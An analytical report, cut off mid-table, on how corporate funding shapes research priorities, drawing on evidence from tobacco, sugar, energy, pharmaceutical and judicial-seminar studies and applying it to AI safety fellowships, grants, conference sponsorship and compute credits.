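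Nineteen of the articles counted research topics by sponsor, and they showed that industry tends to favour products, processes and activities that companies can sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018). Medical companies fund work on drugs and devices, and food companies fund work on single nutrients instead of whole diets, as Fabbri explained in Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. A company can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it, but it can't easily sell a diet. Bero said at the National Academies workshop that gambling companies favour research on the psychology and genetics of addicted gamblers instead of on gambling products, much as tobacco companies once promoted the idea that addiction to smoking was genetic.

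Seven more articles used internal company documents and described companies reshaping whole fields by prioritizing topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The remaining ten were surveys or interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that a sponsor might affect their choice of topic.

The topic counts require careful interpretation. The first row of the table below comes from *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, and the other two come from studies that Hiltner and colleagues reviewed.

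| Research | Common subject | Rarer subject |
|---|---|---|
| Projects sponsored by food companies | Physical inactivity, 40% | Highly processed food, 10% |
| Publications from oil-funded energy centres at Rice and Oxford universities | Markets, geopolitics and security, 74 of 82 | Renewable energy, 5 of 82 |
| Government-funded energy and environment researchers at two Alberta universities | Fossil fuels, 52% | Renewables, biofuels and energy efficiency, 15% |

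None of these rows includes a comparison with independent work. The food companies put 40% of their projects into physical inactivity and 10% into processed food, but this shows a tilt only if other funders divided their projects differently. The tilt would be large if other funders had the reverse proportions. The Alberta researchers had public money, and the government of their oil-producing province might want petroleum research for its own reasons.

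The effect on a whole field also depends on how much of it industry pays for. For example, if 80% of industry-funded studies and 40% of independent ones were about exercise, exercise would take up 44% of the field when industry paid for 10% of all studies, and 64% when it paid for 60%. Industry's preference for a topic therefore matters much more in a field that industry dominates, such as AI.

Interviews may miss industry's influence because, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* points out, researchers may not notice what shapes their choices. The paper adds that corporate interests can also influence scientists who have no direct company ties. If so, comparisons of funded and unfunded researchers will understate industry's effect, because industry has influenced both groups. The paper also acknowledges that other investigations found no significant skew in university research.

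Fabbri and colleagues concluded that corporate interests can drive research away from the questions that matter most for public health. The field as a whole may still lose nothing, but only if public agencies fill the gaps, for example by funding prevention while drug companies pay for drug trials. The dental institute instead adopted much of the sugar industry's list of research priorities. Basil Bibby, a member of the institute's steering committee, recalled in 1990 that the institute was the main source of money for dental research in the United States, and that after it passed over research on foods, no American group had the funds to do significant work on which foods cause tooth decay.

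### How far the comparison with AI holds

Tobacco companies knew that smoking was dangerous and hid it. Some AI companies publicise the dangers of their own products, and OpenAI pays outside researchers to study severe misuse of AI. Anyone who applies the tobacco evidence to AI has to account for that difference.

The argument for comparing tobacco and technology companies is that their methods look alike. Both have paid for academic grants, advisers and meetings, and both started paying more when public opinion turned against them. Abdalla and Abdalla use tobacco mainly as a guide to what to look for in technology companies. They call the analogy imperfect and don't claim that technology companies set out to influence academics. A company's stated concern is also weak evidence of good faith. In 1954 the tobacco companies announced in more than 400 newspapers that people's health was their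 basic responsibility. They later ran programmes to prevent youth smoking, but the real purpose was to fight regulation, according to internal documents described in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*.

An AI company that warns of a catastrophe from its own technology invites regulation, which tobacco companies spent decades trying to avoid. Tobacco companies always wanted less attention to the risks of smoking, whereas attention to catastrophic risks could help or hurt an AI company. Barnes and Bero could treat "not harmful" as a suspicious conclusion because independent research had established that second-hand smoke was harmful, but there is no agreed estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to check a funded study against. Some tests of AI also need access to a company's models, while scientists could study smokers without a cigarette company's help.

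The tobacco campaign of doubt is therefore a poor model for catastrophic risks from AI, at least for companies that publicize those risks themselves. It might still apply to harms that a company would rather not discuss, but the tobacco files can't establish that it does. The findings on biased results apply better to AI. Drug companies openly list the known side effects of their products, and their studies still tend to favour them, so results can be biased even when a company isn't hiding anything about its product. An AI company that pays for a test of its own model has a similar interest in the result.

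The findings on choice of topic depend least on concealment, because a company can prefer questions whose answers it can sell without hiding anything. Sugar is a closer parallel here than tobacco. The sugar industry paid for remedies that would let people go on eating as much sugar as before, and didn't try to deny that sugar damaged teeth. The equivalent in AI would be companies funding filters, monitoring and better training methods, which let them keep selling their models, and funding little research on when to delay or withdraw one. Researchers could test this prediction, which is based on other industries, by sorting AI safety grants by the kind of remedy they study. Finding the pattern wouldn't show that the money was wasted, since fluoride and sealants suited the sugar industry and were also the treatments that worked best.

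Evidence from the older industries is much less useful for judging whether work on catastrophic risks is crowding out work on present harms. Food and tobacco companies mostly steered research towards other causes of a harm, or other remedies for it. They weren't choosing between two unrelated harms from their own products. An AI company could steer research in a similar way without changing the balance between catastrophic and present risks. For example, it could divide its grants evenly between filters against virus-making and filters against fraud, but fund no research on whether it should release the model.

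## Natural experiments on sponsored seminars, corporate donations and research centres

A drug trial may favour its sponsor because the sponsor influenced the researchers, or because it chose researchers and drugs that would have produced the same result anyway. A natural experiment can sometimes distinguish these explanations, because something other than the funder's judgement, such as a waiting list, decides who gets the money or the invitation, or when. A study of seminars for American judges comes closest to this design. Studies of corporate donations, university energy centres and doctors' trips rely on weaker comparisons.

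### Economics courses for judges

From 1976 to 1998 the Law and Economics Center, now at George Mason University, ran a two-week economics course for US federal judges. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. The centre paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Its founder, Henry Manne, recalled that he asked eleven major companies for $10,000 each, relying heavily on antitrust law in his pitch, and that all eleven paid. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had taken the course.

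*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) tested whether the course changed how judges ruled and wrote. It compared judges who all attended, but in different years, because judges who never attended already ruled differently and their habits were changing at a different pace. Suppose a judge voted against regulators in 40% of cases before the course and 60% after it, while colleagues on the same court who attended in other years went from 40% to 45%. The estimated effect would be 15 percentage points.

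Courts assign cases roughly at random, so judges on the same court in the same year hear similar mixes of cases. The course also admitted judges in the order they applied. From 1977 until the late 1980s, it had more applicants than places, so some judges had to wait for later sessions regardless of their views on economics.

After the course, the language of judges' opinions moved about 0.3 standard deviations closer to that of economics, and about 0.5 in the early years, when these ideas were newer to the courts. Votes against federal labour and environmental agencies rose by 16 or 17 percentage points. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The rise was 8 points for other crimes and 4 for drug crimes, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Ash and colleagues think the curriculum may explain the gap, since Milton Friedman, one of the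 lecturers, wanted to legalise drugs.

The main threat to these estimates is that judges may have signed up because their views were already changing. In the three years before they attended, judges had begun to vote against the agencies more often. This trend disappears in some versions of the analysis, including one that controls for how many colleagues had already taken the course, but Ash and colleagues can't rule the problem out. The effect on language fades over time, and it isn't significant if the comparison includes judges who never attended. An earlier draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017), reported that judges picked up economics language from colleagues who had taken the course, but the later version found little evidence that the course affected attendees' colleagues.

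Only about 100 usable cases concerned antitrust, the subject Manne had stressed to donors, and the results for them were mostly too noisy to interpret. The study therefore can't confirm whether the donors got what they paid for.

The study also can't separate the effect of the sponsors' money from that of the teaching, because nobody ran the same course at public expense. The estimates cover everything that came with attendance, including the material the centre mailed to judges afterwards and the later events it invited them to. The changed rulings weren't necessarily worse. Ash and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges with this training had fewer of their antitrust decisions appealed. Judges appointed by both parties, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, praised the course.

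The speakers were more balanced than the syllabus. Manne invited liberal economists as well as conservative ones, but George Priest, who taught there regularly, recalled that Manne kept the liberals to topics far from their own work. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous," Priest wrote. Paul Samuelson usually lectured on personal investing. Anyone judging the course by its speaker list would have missed this, and the same could happen with an AI meeting that invites critics but chooses their topics.

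Courts assign judges their cases, so the study measures how judges decided those cases and provides very little evidence about which problems they would have chosen to work on. That is a serious drawback for a question about priorities. Nonprofits choose what to work on, so the next study is more useful on this point despite its weaker design.

### Donations to nonprofits

US federal agencies must publish proposed rules and consider public comments. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matches comments submitted between 2003 and 2016 with donations from the foundations of large American companies. A drug company and a health charity will often comment on the same rules whether or not money passes between them, so the paper tests whether each company and nonprofit pair did so more than usual just after a donation.

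A company and a nonprofit were more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had recently donated to the nonprofit. In a typical year, 0.175% of all possible company-nonprofit pairs commented on the same rule. A donation in that year or the year before was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76%. In the strictest version of the analysis the increase was 46%, and donations made the year after the comments had no such link. After a donation, the nonprofit's comments also became more similar to the donor's, but only by 6.1% of a standard deviation, and the statistical evidence for this was weak.

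Regulators may have responded to grantees' comments. When a recent grantee commented on the same rule as its corporate donor, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 0.16 standard deviations more similar to the donor's comment. Agencies that name commenters also cited the donor about 33% more often in these cases. These results held after Bertrand and colleagues controlled for the donor's spending on lobbying that agency, although they had to estimate that spending and couldn't observe private meetings or calls.

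The timing could have an innocent explanation. In 2010 Bank of America's foundation gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for affordable credit for poorer families and minorities. The next year both told regulators that strict rules on safe mortgages would shut out borrowers. Greenlining had its own reasons to say so, and may have said it without the grant. Bertrand and colleagues accept that companies might donate just when a nonprofit happens to agree with them, which would help it speak without changing its message, but they doubt that companies can usually time their donations so precisely. Even if companies can, regulators who don't know about the money will hear more from one side and mistake it for independent support.

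Some nonprofits seem to have changed their message for money. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from a power company and filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. Elsewhere the donor looked for people who already agreed with it, a practice called industrial selection. In an internal budget for 1994, the Mobil Foundation justified a $15,000 grant to a marine research station in Bermuda partly because one scientist's findings were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities".

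The statistics fit selection at least as well as persuasion. Bertrand and colleagues measured how negative each comment was and found that a donation didn't bring the nonprofit's tone closer to the company's. They ran this test to check that nonprofits weren't using the donor's words to argue the opposite, but the tones should also have converged if grants had often turned critics into supporters. The evidence is stronger that donations influenced which rules the nonprofits discussed, which is a form of agenda-setting.

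*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), a companion study by Bertrand, Bombardini and two co-authors, estimated that only about 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. In *Hall of Mirrors*, research and policy nonprofits, the closest match to AI think tanks, seemed less responsive to donations than other nonprofits, though that finding was marginal. The data leave out gifts that companies make directly and large gifts by their executives, because nobody can trace them reliably. A similar study of AI that relied on corporate foundations would therefore miss most of the important funding channels.

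### Energy centres and natural gas

Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, examined reports from 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. The study is often cited as evidence of funder influence, though it isn't a natural experiment. They used VADER, a program that rates text as positive or negative from the words in it, to score 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned an energy source. Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy, and were as positive about gas as the industry's trade groups. At centres less dependent on that money, solar and hydro power scored higher than gas.

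Jason Bordoff and Geoffrey Heal of Columbia University objected to both the measure and the comparison. Bordoff has a stake in the answer because he works at Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the centres the study classed as fossil-funded, but their criticism of the measure is easy to check. VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. In *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025), they tested it on the sentence "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas". The sentence scored 0.735 on a scale from −1 to 1, which counts as strongly positive.

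About a third of the 1,556 extracts from the Columbia centre weren't sentences; they included tables, page headers and a list of acknowledgements. VADER rated 68% of the extracts positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in each one, it rated 24% positive and 65% neutral.

This shows that the scores don't measure what their label suggests, but it doesn't disprove the difference between the two groups. If the crude measure inflated every centre's score equally, the gap would remain. Bordoff and Heal report new scores for only one centre, so we don't know whether ChatGPT would also cut the positive share by 44 points at the centres with less fossil fuel money. Running the better measure on all 26 centres would settle that part of the dispute.

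Better scoring wouldn't fix the comparison, because the centres write about different subjects. The Columbia centre covers the geopolitics of energy, including Russian gas exports, while many of the less dependent centres concentrate on climate and sustainability. Their reports will mention gas in different ways whoever pays for them. In *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), Bordoff and Heal add that the study's results for oil are the opposite of what funder influence would predict, with the less dependent centres more favourable to oil. That is awkward for the theory, since most of the companies funding these centres earn more from oil than from gas.

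The difference in subjects may, however, be part of the funding's effect on research agendas. If oil companies prefer to fund centres that study markets and geopolitics, their money could lead to more of that research without making any report less accurate. Or the centres might have chosen those subjects first and found sponsors later. The study has no measurements from before and after the funding began, so it doesn't show which happened.

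A Columbia committee on fossil fuel funding, which read both sides of the dispute, found that fossil fuel companies supplied 0.1% of the university's sponsored research funding between the 2019 and 2024 financial years and about 3% of gifts for research and other academic work (Columbia University, 2026). The money was unevenly spread, so these averages are a poor guide to any one centre. The same caution applies when a university reports that little of its total budget comes from AI companies.

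### Sponsored trips and meals for doctors

Drug companies have long invited doctors to conferences and bought them meals, and prescriptions are a good record of what the doctors did next. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a 2017 review, describes a study of doctors who attended a company's symposium with all expenses paid. They then prescribed two of the company's drugs about three times as often as before, though they insisted that the trip had made no difference.

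The study compared the doctors' prescribing with their own earlier habits. Prescriptions tripled, which is hard to dismiss, but they might have been rising anyway, for example because a drug was new, and the company may have invited doctors who were already interested. The doctors' denials that they were influenced matter more for AI. If people can change their habits this much without noticing, a fellow's or a legislator's assurance that a sponsored event had no effect is weak evidence.

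The findings on meals are less consistent. The same review found no significant link between industry-paid lunches or dinners and requests for a hospital to stock the company's drug, although doctors who took money to attend symposia or do research made more such requests. Another review, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, cites a survey in which obstetricians and gynaecologists who more often ate industry-funded food relied more on sales representatives when deciding whether to prescribe new drugs. Those doctors may have eaten with the representatives because they already valued their advice.

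Large studies of payments have the same weakness. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* covered 667,278 doctors and found that those who took any industry payment were more likely to prescribe expensive drugs of uncertain benefit. In *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia*, prescribers who took gifts worth less than $500 a year had an average cost of $114 per prescription claim, compared with $85 for those who took none. The second study acknowledges that companies may target people who already prescribe expensive drugs.

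*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* gives some idea of how much earlier differences between paid and unpaid doctors could matter. It matched doctors who received payments related to the drug in 2016 with similar doctors who didn't. In 2017 the paid doctors had 57.8 more insulin claims each, but this gap had grown by only 2.4 claims since 2016, so about 96% of it was already there the year before. Payments made in 2016 or earlier may have caused some of that earlier gap, so the effect could be larger than 2.4 claims. Still, attributing all 57.8 claims to the payments would probably greatly overstate their effect.

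### How these settings compare with AI programmes

None of these studies covers an AI programme, so applying them to AI fellowships and roundtables is an inference. But in both settings, someone selects the guests or sets the admission rules, someone decides what they read and discuss, and contact often continues after the event. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, for example, gives outside researchers company mentors for about five months, far longer than Manne had with the judges.

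Fellowships might have a larger effect because they involve longer contact, but AI fellows also tend to know the subject already. The course changed judges' language most when economics was new to the courts. Judges in 1977 were more like legislators hearing about AI risks for the first time than like researchers who have already written a thesis on one of those risks. I therefore expect sponsored briefings for newcomers to change more minds than fellowships for specialists, though fellowships could still change the field by keeping those specialists in it.

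AI programmes are also harder to study than the judges' seminars. Fellowship organisers usually pick the applicants they like best instead of accepting them in the order they apply. Fellows aren't randomly assigned problems as judges are assigned cases, and much of their work is confidential. It is harder to tell which risks an AI company wants fellows to study than which drugs a drug company wants doctors to prescribe.

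### A near-miss study of AI fellowships

A fellowship programme could test its effect by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Suppose reviewers score 300 applicants on a 100-point scale, and the 40 who score 82 or higher get places. Someone who scored 83 is probably much like someone who scored 81, so a difference in their later work is more likely to come from the fellowship than from their earlier interests. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

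The researchers would collect each person's papers, public memos and contributions to bills from two years before they applied to several years after. Readers who didn't know who had won a place would then sort each document by the risk it addressed. The researchers would need to analyse work done during a placement separately, because a fellow in an office that handles fraud will write about fraud whatever the fellowship taught. Work done after the placement better reflects the fellow's own priorities.

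Both the number of documents and the share on each risk matter. If near-miss applicants each wrote two papers on catastrophic risks and two on present harms, while fellows each wrote six and four, the share on catastrophic risks would be 50% for the applicants and 60% for the fellows. A study that reported only the shares would make this look like a loss for present harms, even though the fellows would have written twice as many papers about them.

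The biggest practical problem is sample size. Suppose half of the near-miss applicants later work mainly on catastrophic risks, compared with 60% of fellows. A study would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. A programme with 40 places a year would take almost ten years to produce enough fellows, even if all of them had scored close to the cutoff. Pooling records from several programmes would help, as would adjusting for what people worked on before they applied. If earlier and later topics had a correlation of 0.7, that adjustment would reduce the number needed to about 200 in each group.

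Some rejected applicants will find a similar fellowship elsewhere. If 30% of them did, a true effect of 10 points would look like 7 points. Researchers would need to record those other fellowships and who paid for them.

The near-miss comparison would also overlook industrial selection, because it starts after reviewers have scored the applications. A programme could detect selection by giving its reviewers pairs of invented applications with the same qualifications, one proposing to study whether chatbots help people make viruses and the other to study discrimination by hiring software. The reviewers would need to consent beforehand. If the virus proposals consistently scored higher, the programme would be changing the field's priorities through admissions, even if the fellowship changed no one's interests.

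Neither test separates the sponsor's influence from that of the training. A programme could do this by randomly assigning fellows to a reading list chosen by the sponsor or one chosen by an independent panel, and keeping everything else the same. Roundtables could use a simpler method, in which an organiser with 100 suitable guests and 50 seats draws names by lot, then compares which risks the two groups raise over the following year. In either case, the organisers should ask people for permission to follow their later work before choosing among them, since those who miss out have little reason to agree afterwards.

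## Company grants and conference sponsorship in the AI research record

Companies choose which AI researchers to fund, and there is no waiting list, like the one for the judges' course, that would allow a fair comparison between those who got the money and those who didn't. Most of the evidence therefore consists of counts of researchers who took company money, papers that acknowledge it and conferences that depend on it.

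### Researchers with company ties

The best-known counts of industry ties come from the *Grey Hoodie* paper, which Abdalla and Abdalla released in 2020 and published the next year. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They noted whether any of the companies had ever given each professor a grant or award, paid for part of their graduate education or employed them, even as an intern.

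Abdalla and Abdalla's most quoted figure is that 58% of AI ethics faculty had received money directly from large technology companies. The four departments they studied had 49 professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015. Abdalla and Abdalla found enough information about 33 of these professors, 19 of whom had received a grant or award from the companies. The share among all 49 would be 39% if none of the other 16 had received one, and 71% if all of them had. The 58% may be too high, because one award listed on a website was enough to count a professor as funded, but counting a professor as unfunded required a fuller record.

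The paper's 84% figure covers computer science professors in general and uses a much looser test. Of the 148 with enough information, 125 had at some point received a grant, graduate funding or a job from one of the companies. Princeton CITP later wrote that 84% of computer science professors receive at least some industry funding, but that figure includes people whose only tie was a summer internship decades ago. The 58% figure counts direct grants and awards, and by that measure the share among all computer science professors was 52%, or 77 of 149.

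Companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists for funding. Among professors who worked on any kind of AI, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had received direct funding. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that the pattern may not hold outside elite universities. They also didn't record what each grant paid for, so their figures can't show whether the money changed what anyone studied.

### Papers with company funding

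In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences from 1998 to 2022. They used funding details from the Scopus database, which takes them mainly from acknowledgements. Companies funded 0.6% of papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, public and non-profit bodies funded 51%, and the rest named no funder.

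Gnewuch and Ruas counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so their list of 216 companies extends far beyond the technology giants in the study's title. The 10% figure is still a minimum, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and the count leaves out free computing and data.

Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from the 2015 to 2019 meetings of three leading conferences. Of the papers whose authors gave only university affiliations, 15% to 20% named a company in their acknowledgements. Some of those authors may have been thanking a colleague rather than a funder.

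| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | AI ethics professors who had ever received a company grant or award | 58% (19 of 33) |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | All computer science professors, same test | 52% (77 of 149) |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | All computer science professors, any past tie | 84% (125 of 148) |
| Hagendorff and Meding | University papers that named a company in the acknowledgements | 15–20% |
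| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers with a company funder, 2018–2022 | 10% |

A professor who won a Google award in 2010 counts as company-funded for life in the first three rows. In the last row, a paper by that professor counts only if Scopus lists a company as a funder.

### Citations, insularity and recency

Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. This gap matters for industrial selection because newcomers tend to copy successful researchers. But companies also hire academics who are already well known, and they fund software tools that other researchers cite. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13% that Gnewuch and Ruas state.

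The study's headline comparison exaggerates the citation advantage of company-funded papers. It classes 12% of them as highly cited, against 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of unfunded ones. The calculation uses the h5-index, the largest number *h* for which *h* papers from a five-year period have at least *h* citations each. Each group's index served as its threshold, so a paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited among the 4,801 company-funded papers, but 893 among the 25,190 with public or non-profit funding.

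Gnewuch and Ruas also call company-funded research insular, because it cites other company-funded papers more than the average paper does. The difference is two percentage points, and it is larger for the other two groups, publicly or non-profit-funded papers and unfunded papers, when they cite their own group. Company-funded papers also cite slightly newer work, which is 4.8 years old on average, compared with 4.9 years for papers with public or non-profit funding and about 5 for unfunded ones.

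None of these measures shows which risks researchers study. Suppose one company-funded paper tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a virus, and another tests whether it marks down older job applicants. Both could have 86 citations and equally recent references, which would make them identical in the data. If companies stopped funding the second kind of paper, the averages might not change. The study's closest measure of topic is the academic field of the papers cited, such as linguistics or mathematics. The ten conferences also don't include NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, or FAccT, the main one on fairness and accountability in computing.

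Hagendorff and Meding searched papers for words such as "fairness", "privacy", "security" and "AI safety". Company and university papers used them about equally often, with a difference of 3 percentage points that was barely significant. This is evidence against the idea that company researchers ignore the social effects of their work. However, the list combined terms for catastrophic risks and present harms, so the results can't show which got more attention.

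### Reliance on company models

Companies can also influence researchers who have never had a grant, because those researchers build on company models and datasets. For *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language technology. Of these, 87 used at least one pre-trained model (one already trained on a large body of data), and companies make nearly all such models. Companies also helped produce most of the recent datasets and record scores that the papers cited.

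Aitken and colleagues calculated that researchers cited company work at least three times as often as expected, given that only 13.3% of that year's papers in the field had a company author. That is a low baseline, because a useful model attracts far more citations than an ordinary paper whoever makes it, and 44 of the 100 sampled papers had a company author. Only three of the sampled papers dealt with ethics, too few to compare the harms they studied.

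Aitken and colleagues state that their findings don't prove capture. Proving it would require showing that researchers would have asked different questions, or discussed their results differently, if they hadn't relied on companies. Aitken and colleagues suggest comparing periods, or branches of the field, with more and less company involvement.

### Who pays for conferences

Computer scientists present much of their most important work at conferences, so a sponsor can reach a large part of the field in one week. Princeton CITP reviewed the sponsors of 25 leading conferences from 2019 to 2021. The ten that supported the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google. The only frequent sponsor from outside industry was the US National Science Foundation, which typically gave $15,000 to $25,000.

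Abdalla and Abdalla reported that at least two big technology companies had sponsored NeurIPS at the highest level every year since 2015, and that the number later rose above five. They also reported that all but one of the conference's workshops on ethics and fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a big technology company. The exception, a workshop on AI in finance, featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

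The most detailed accounts come from FAccT, where much of the research concerns present harms. In 2022 its sponsors gave $365,000, nearly half the conference's cost. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, report that companies gave 71% of this, including $75,000 each from Amazon, DeepMind and Sony AI. Foundations gave the rest. Companies therefore paid for about a third of the conference.

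Sponsors get publicity, free places and, for larger sums, the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* gives them no say over papers, speakers or prizes, and puts all contributions into one fund. These rules block the most direct forms of agenda-setting, but Barocas and Hildebrandt still list distortion of the research agenda among the risks. They also warn that sponsors gain an advantage in recruiting young researchers, and that a conference can't easily refuse demands from a company it depends on.

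People disagree about how much conferences depend on sponsors. FAccT's registration fees in 2022 fell nearly $200,000 short of what Barocas and Hildebrandt counted as essential costs. A one-off gift of $223,000 from ACM, the computing society that runs the conference, could have closed the gap, but that money was about to run out. ACL, an association for language research, thanked the sponsors of its 2026 conference, including Meta, Apple and Alibaba Cloud, and said it "could not take place" without them. In a comment on the Princeton CITP article, machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich disagreed with the general claim that conferences depend on sponsors. He said every conference he had been involved with covered its core costs from registration fees and spent company money on extras it could cut, such as student travel.

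Organisers have sometimes refused company sponsorship. In 2021 FAccT paused Google's sponsorship after two of the company's most outspoken AI researchers left, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts’ exit*. The next year FAccT's steering committee rejected Google and Meta but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that such votes penalise companies that have recently been in the news, while similar companies are accepted.

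A company's sponsorship payment is a poor measure of its presence at a conference. Microsoft gave FAccT only $5,000 in 2022, but seven of the 72 people on the steering committee had ties to Microsoft, more than had ties to any other company.

### How researchers describe company influence

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) focuses on what industry ties keep out of the research record. Work that nobody did doesn't appear in a database of published papers, but researchers can sometimes explain why they didn't do it.

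For *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research* (2024), Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics in the United States, Britain and Australia between May 2022 and March 2023. All belonged to university research networks with an AI label. One described the effect of company money on universities as "gravitational influence".

Much of the pressure came from public institutions. National funders and universities reward partnerships with companies, so researchers who want a promotion or a public grant have a reason to find a company partner. One humanities scholar made a pragmatic choice to "shape a research agenda that could get funded". Another said colleagues were rebranding themselves as AI ethics researchers because public funders were withdrawing from the humanities and AI ethics still had a little money. As in health research, comparing company-funded and publicly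 funded work may therefore understate companies' influence.

Some of the academics had changed their research plans to suit companies. Others resisted by disputing narrow definitions of AI, or by describing their existing work in terms that would appeal to industry. Relabelling lets researchers keep their subject, but it could mislead anyone who measures priorities from titles and abstracts. For example, researchers may present a study of workplace surveillance as a study of "responsible AI" without changing the work. Several of the academics worried more about companies losing interest in them than about company influence.

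Berman and colleagues don't report how many people gave each answer, so it's unclear whether adapting was more common than resisting. They recruited participants directly and through referrals. Researchers who avoid industry may be less likely to join networks that broker partnerships with it.

### The case for company grants

Defenders of company funding argue that it has paid for things that public funders did not. FAccT's accounts partly support this. In 2022 the conference spent $270,000 on travel, accessibility and diversity programmes, slightly more than the $260,000 it received from companies, and no government agency sponsored it. That spending helped students, campaigners and scholars from poorer universities to attend. Many of them have little reason to avoid criticising the sponsors.

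Barocas and Hildebrandt add that a conference that replaces company sponsorship with foundation money may be competing with campaign groups that have no other source of funding. They also describe sponsorship as a kind of tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems under discussion, though they would prefer an actual tax, with public bodies distributing the revenue.

The argument is harder to check for research grants. Public and non-profit bodies fund about five times as many conference papers as companies do, so the field as a whole doesn't depend on company grants, but particular topics might. Amazon and the National Science Foundation jointly sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. Without Amazon, the programme might have been smaller, or the foundation might have paid for all of it.

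Some prominent critics have company ties themselves. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, and part of his funding came from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. Solon Barocas, who works at Microsoft Research and declared the conflict, helped write a recommendation to limit each organisation to two people on FAccT's steering committee, when Microsoft had seven. Criticism can still harm a researcher's career. Former Google researcher Timnit Gebru said the company fired her after she resisted efforts to suppress her work on discrimination by AI, according to the New Statesman. Abdalla told the magazine that the first to refuse company money lose funding that everyone else keeps.

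Dietterich also suggested that companies have hired so many professors that academics may be setting the companies' research agenda. Hagendorff and Meding found that company papers took up popular topics about two years before university papers did, which could mean that companies lead the field or that they hired the academics who were already leading it. Dietterich thought that universities, companies and governments want the same answers to many technical questions, such as how to make systems more reliable. He made an exception for questions about who gains or loses power from AI, which he thought needed steady money from governments and foundations because companies might withdraw theirs.

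### Filling gaps or selecting researchers

A company that fills gaps in public funding can leave the same publication record as one that practises industrial selection, which means funding researchers whose work already tends to favour the company. In both cases the funded researchers are sincere and productive, and a few of them criticise the company. Anyone trying to tell the two apart would need to know which proposals the company rejected and what happened to those proposals.

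Suppose a company receives 100 sound proposals on filtering harmful output and 100 on when to withdraw a model from sale, and it funds 30 on filtering and 5 on withdrawal. If public agencies already fund plenty of research on withdrawal and very little on filtering, the company may be filling a gap. If they fund neither, gap-filling can't explain the difference, and selection by topic becomes the better explanation.

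What happened to the 165 rejected proposals would show how much the company's choice mattered. If most applicants did the work anyway with other money, the company has little control over the field. If those who wanted to study withdrawal dropped the subject or switched to filters, the company's preferences are changing what the field studies. A company could also pay for research that nobody else would support, but choose only the parts of it that it likes.

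Renewals provide another test, and a better way to use the evidence from prominent critics. Researchers could compare renewal rates for grant holders whose results embarrassed the company and equally productive ones whose results pleased it. Equal rates, such as 60% in both groups, would support the defence. If the company renewed 60% of the grants with welcome results but only 20% of those with embarrassing ones, it would be selecting researchers, even if every first grant had gone to a critic.

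## Compute credits and access to models

Researchers can spend compute credits only on the donor's computers or models, usually within a year, while a cash grant can also pay for a student's salary, a survey or a rival company's software. Companies generally value credits at list price, the price an ordinary customer would pay. If a company spends $300 to provide computing that it sells for $1,000, then $1 million in credits costs it $300,000, or less if the machines would otherwise have been idle.

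Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* restrict credits to Google's cloud products, forbid recipients to sell or transfer them, and describe the credits as having no commercial value. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers who move to another university can't take their credits with them and have to apply again.

### Current programmes

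Model credits pay for the use of a company's AI models through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. Cloud credits pay for rented computers on which researchers can run or train their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly give model credits, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft give cloud credits.

| Company | Maximum per award | Time limit | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1,000 | 12 months | Responsible use, risks and social effects of AI |
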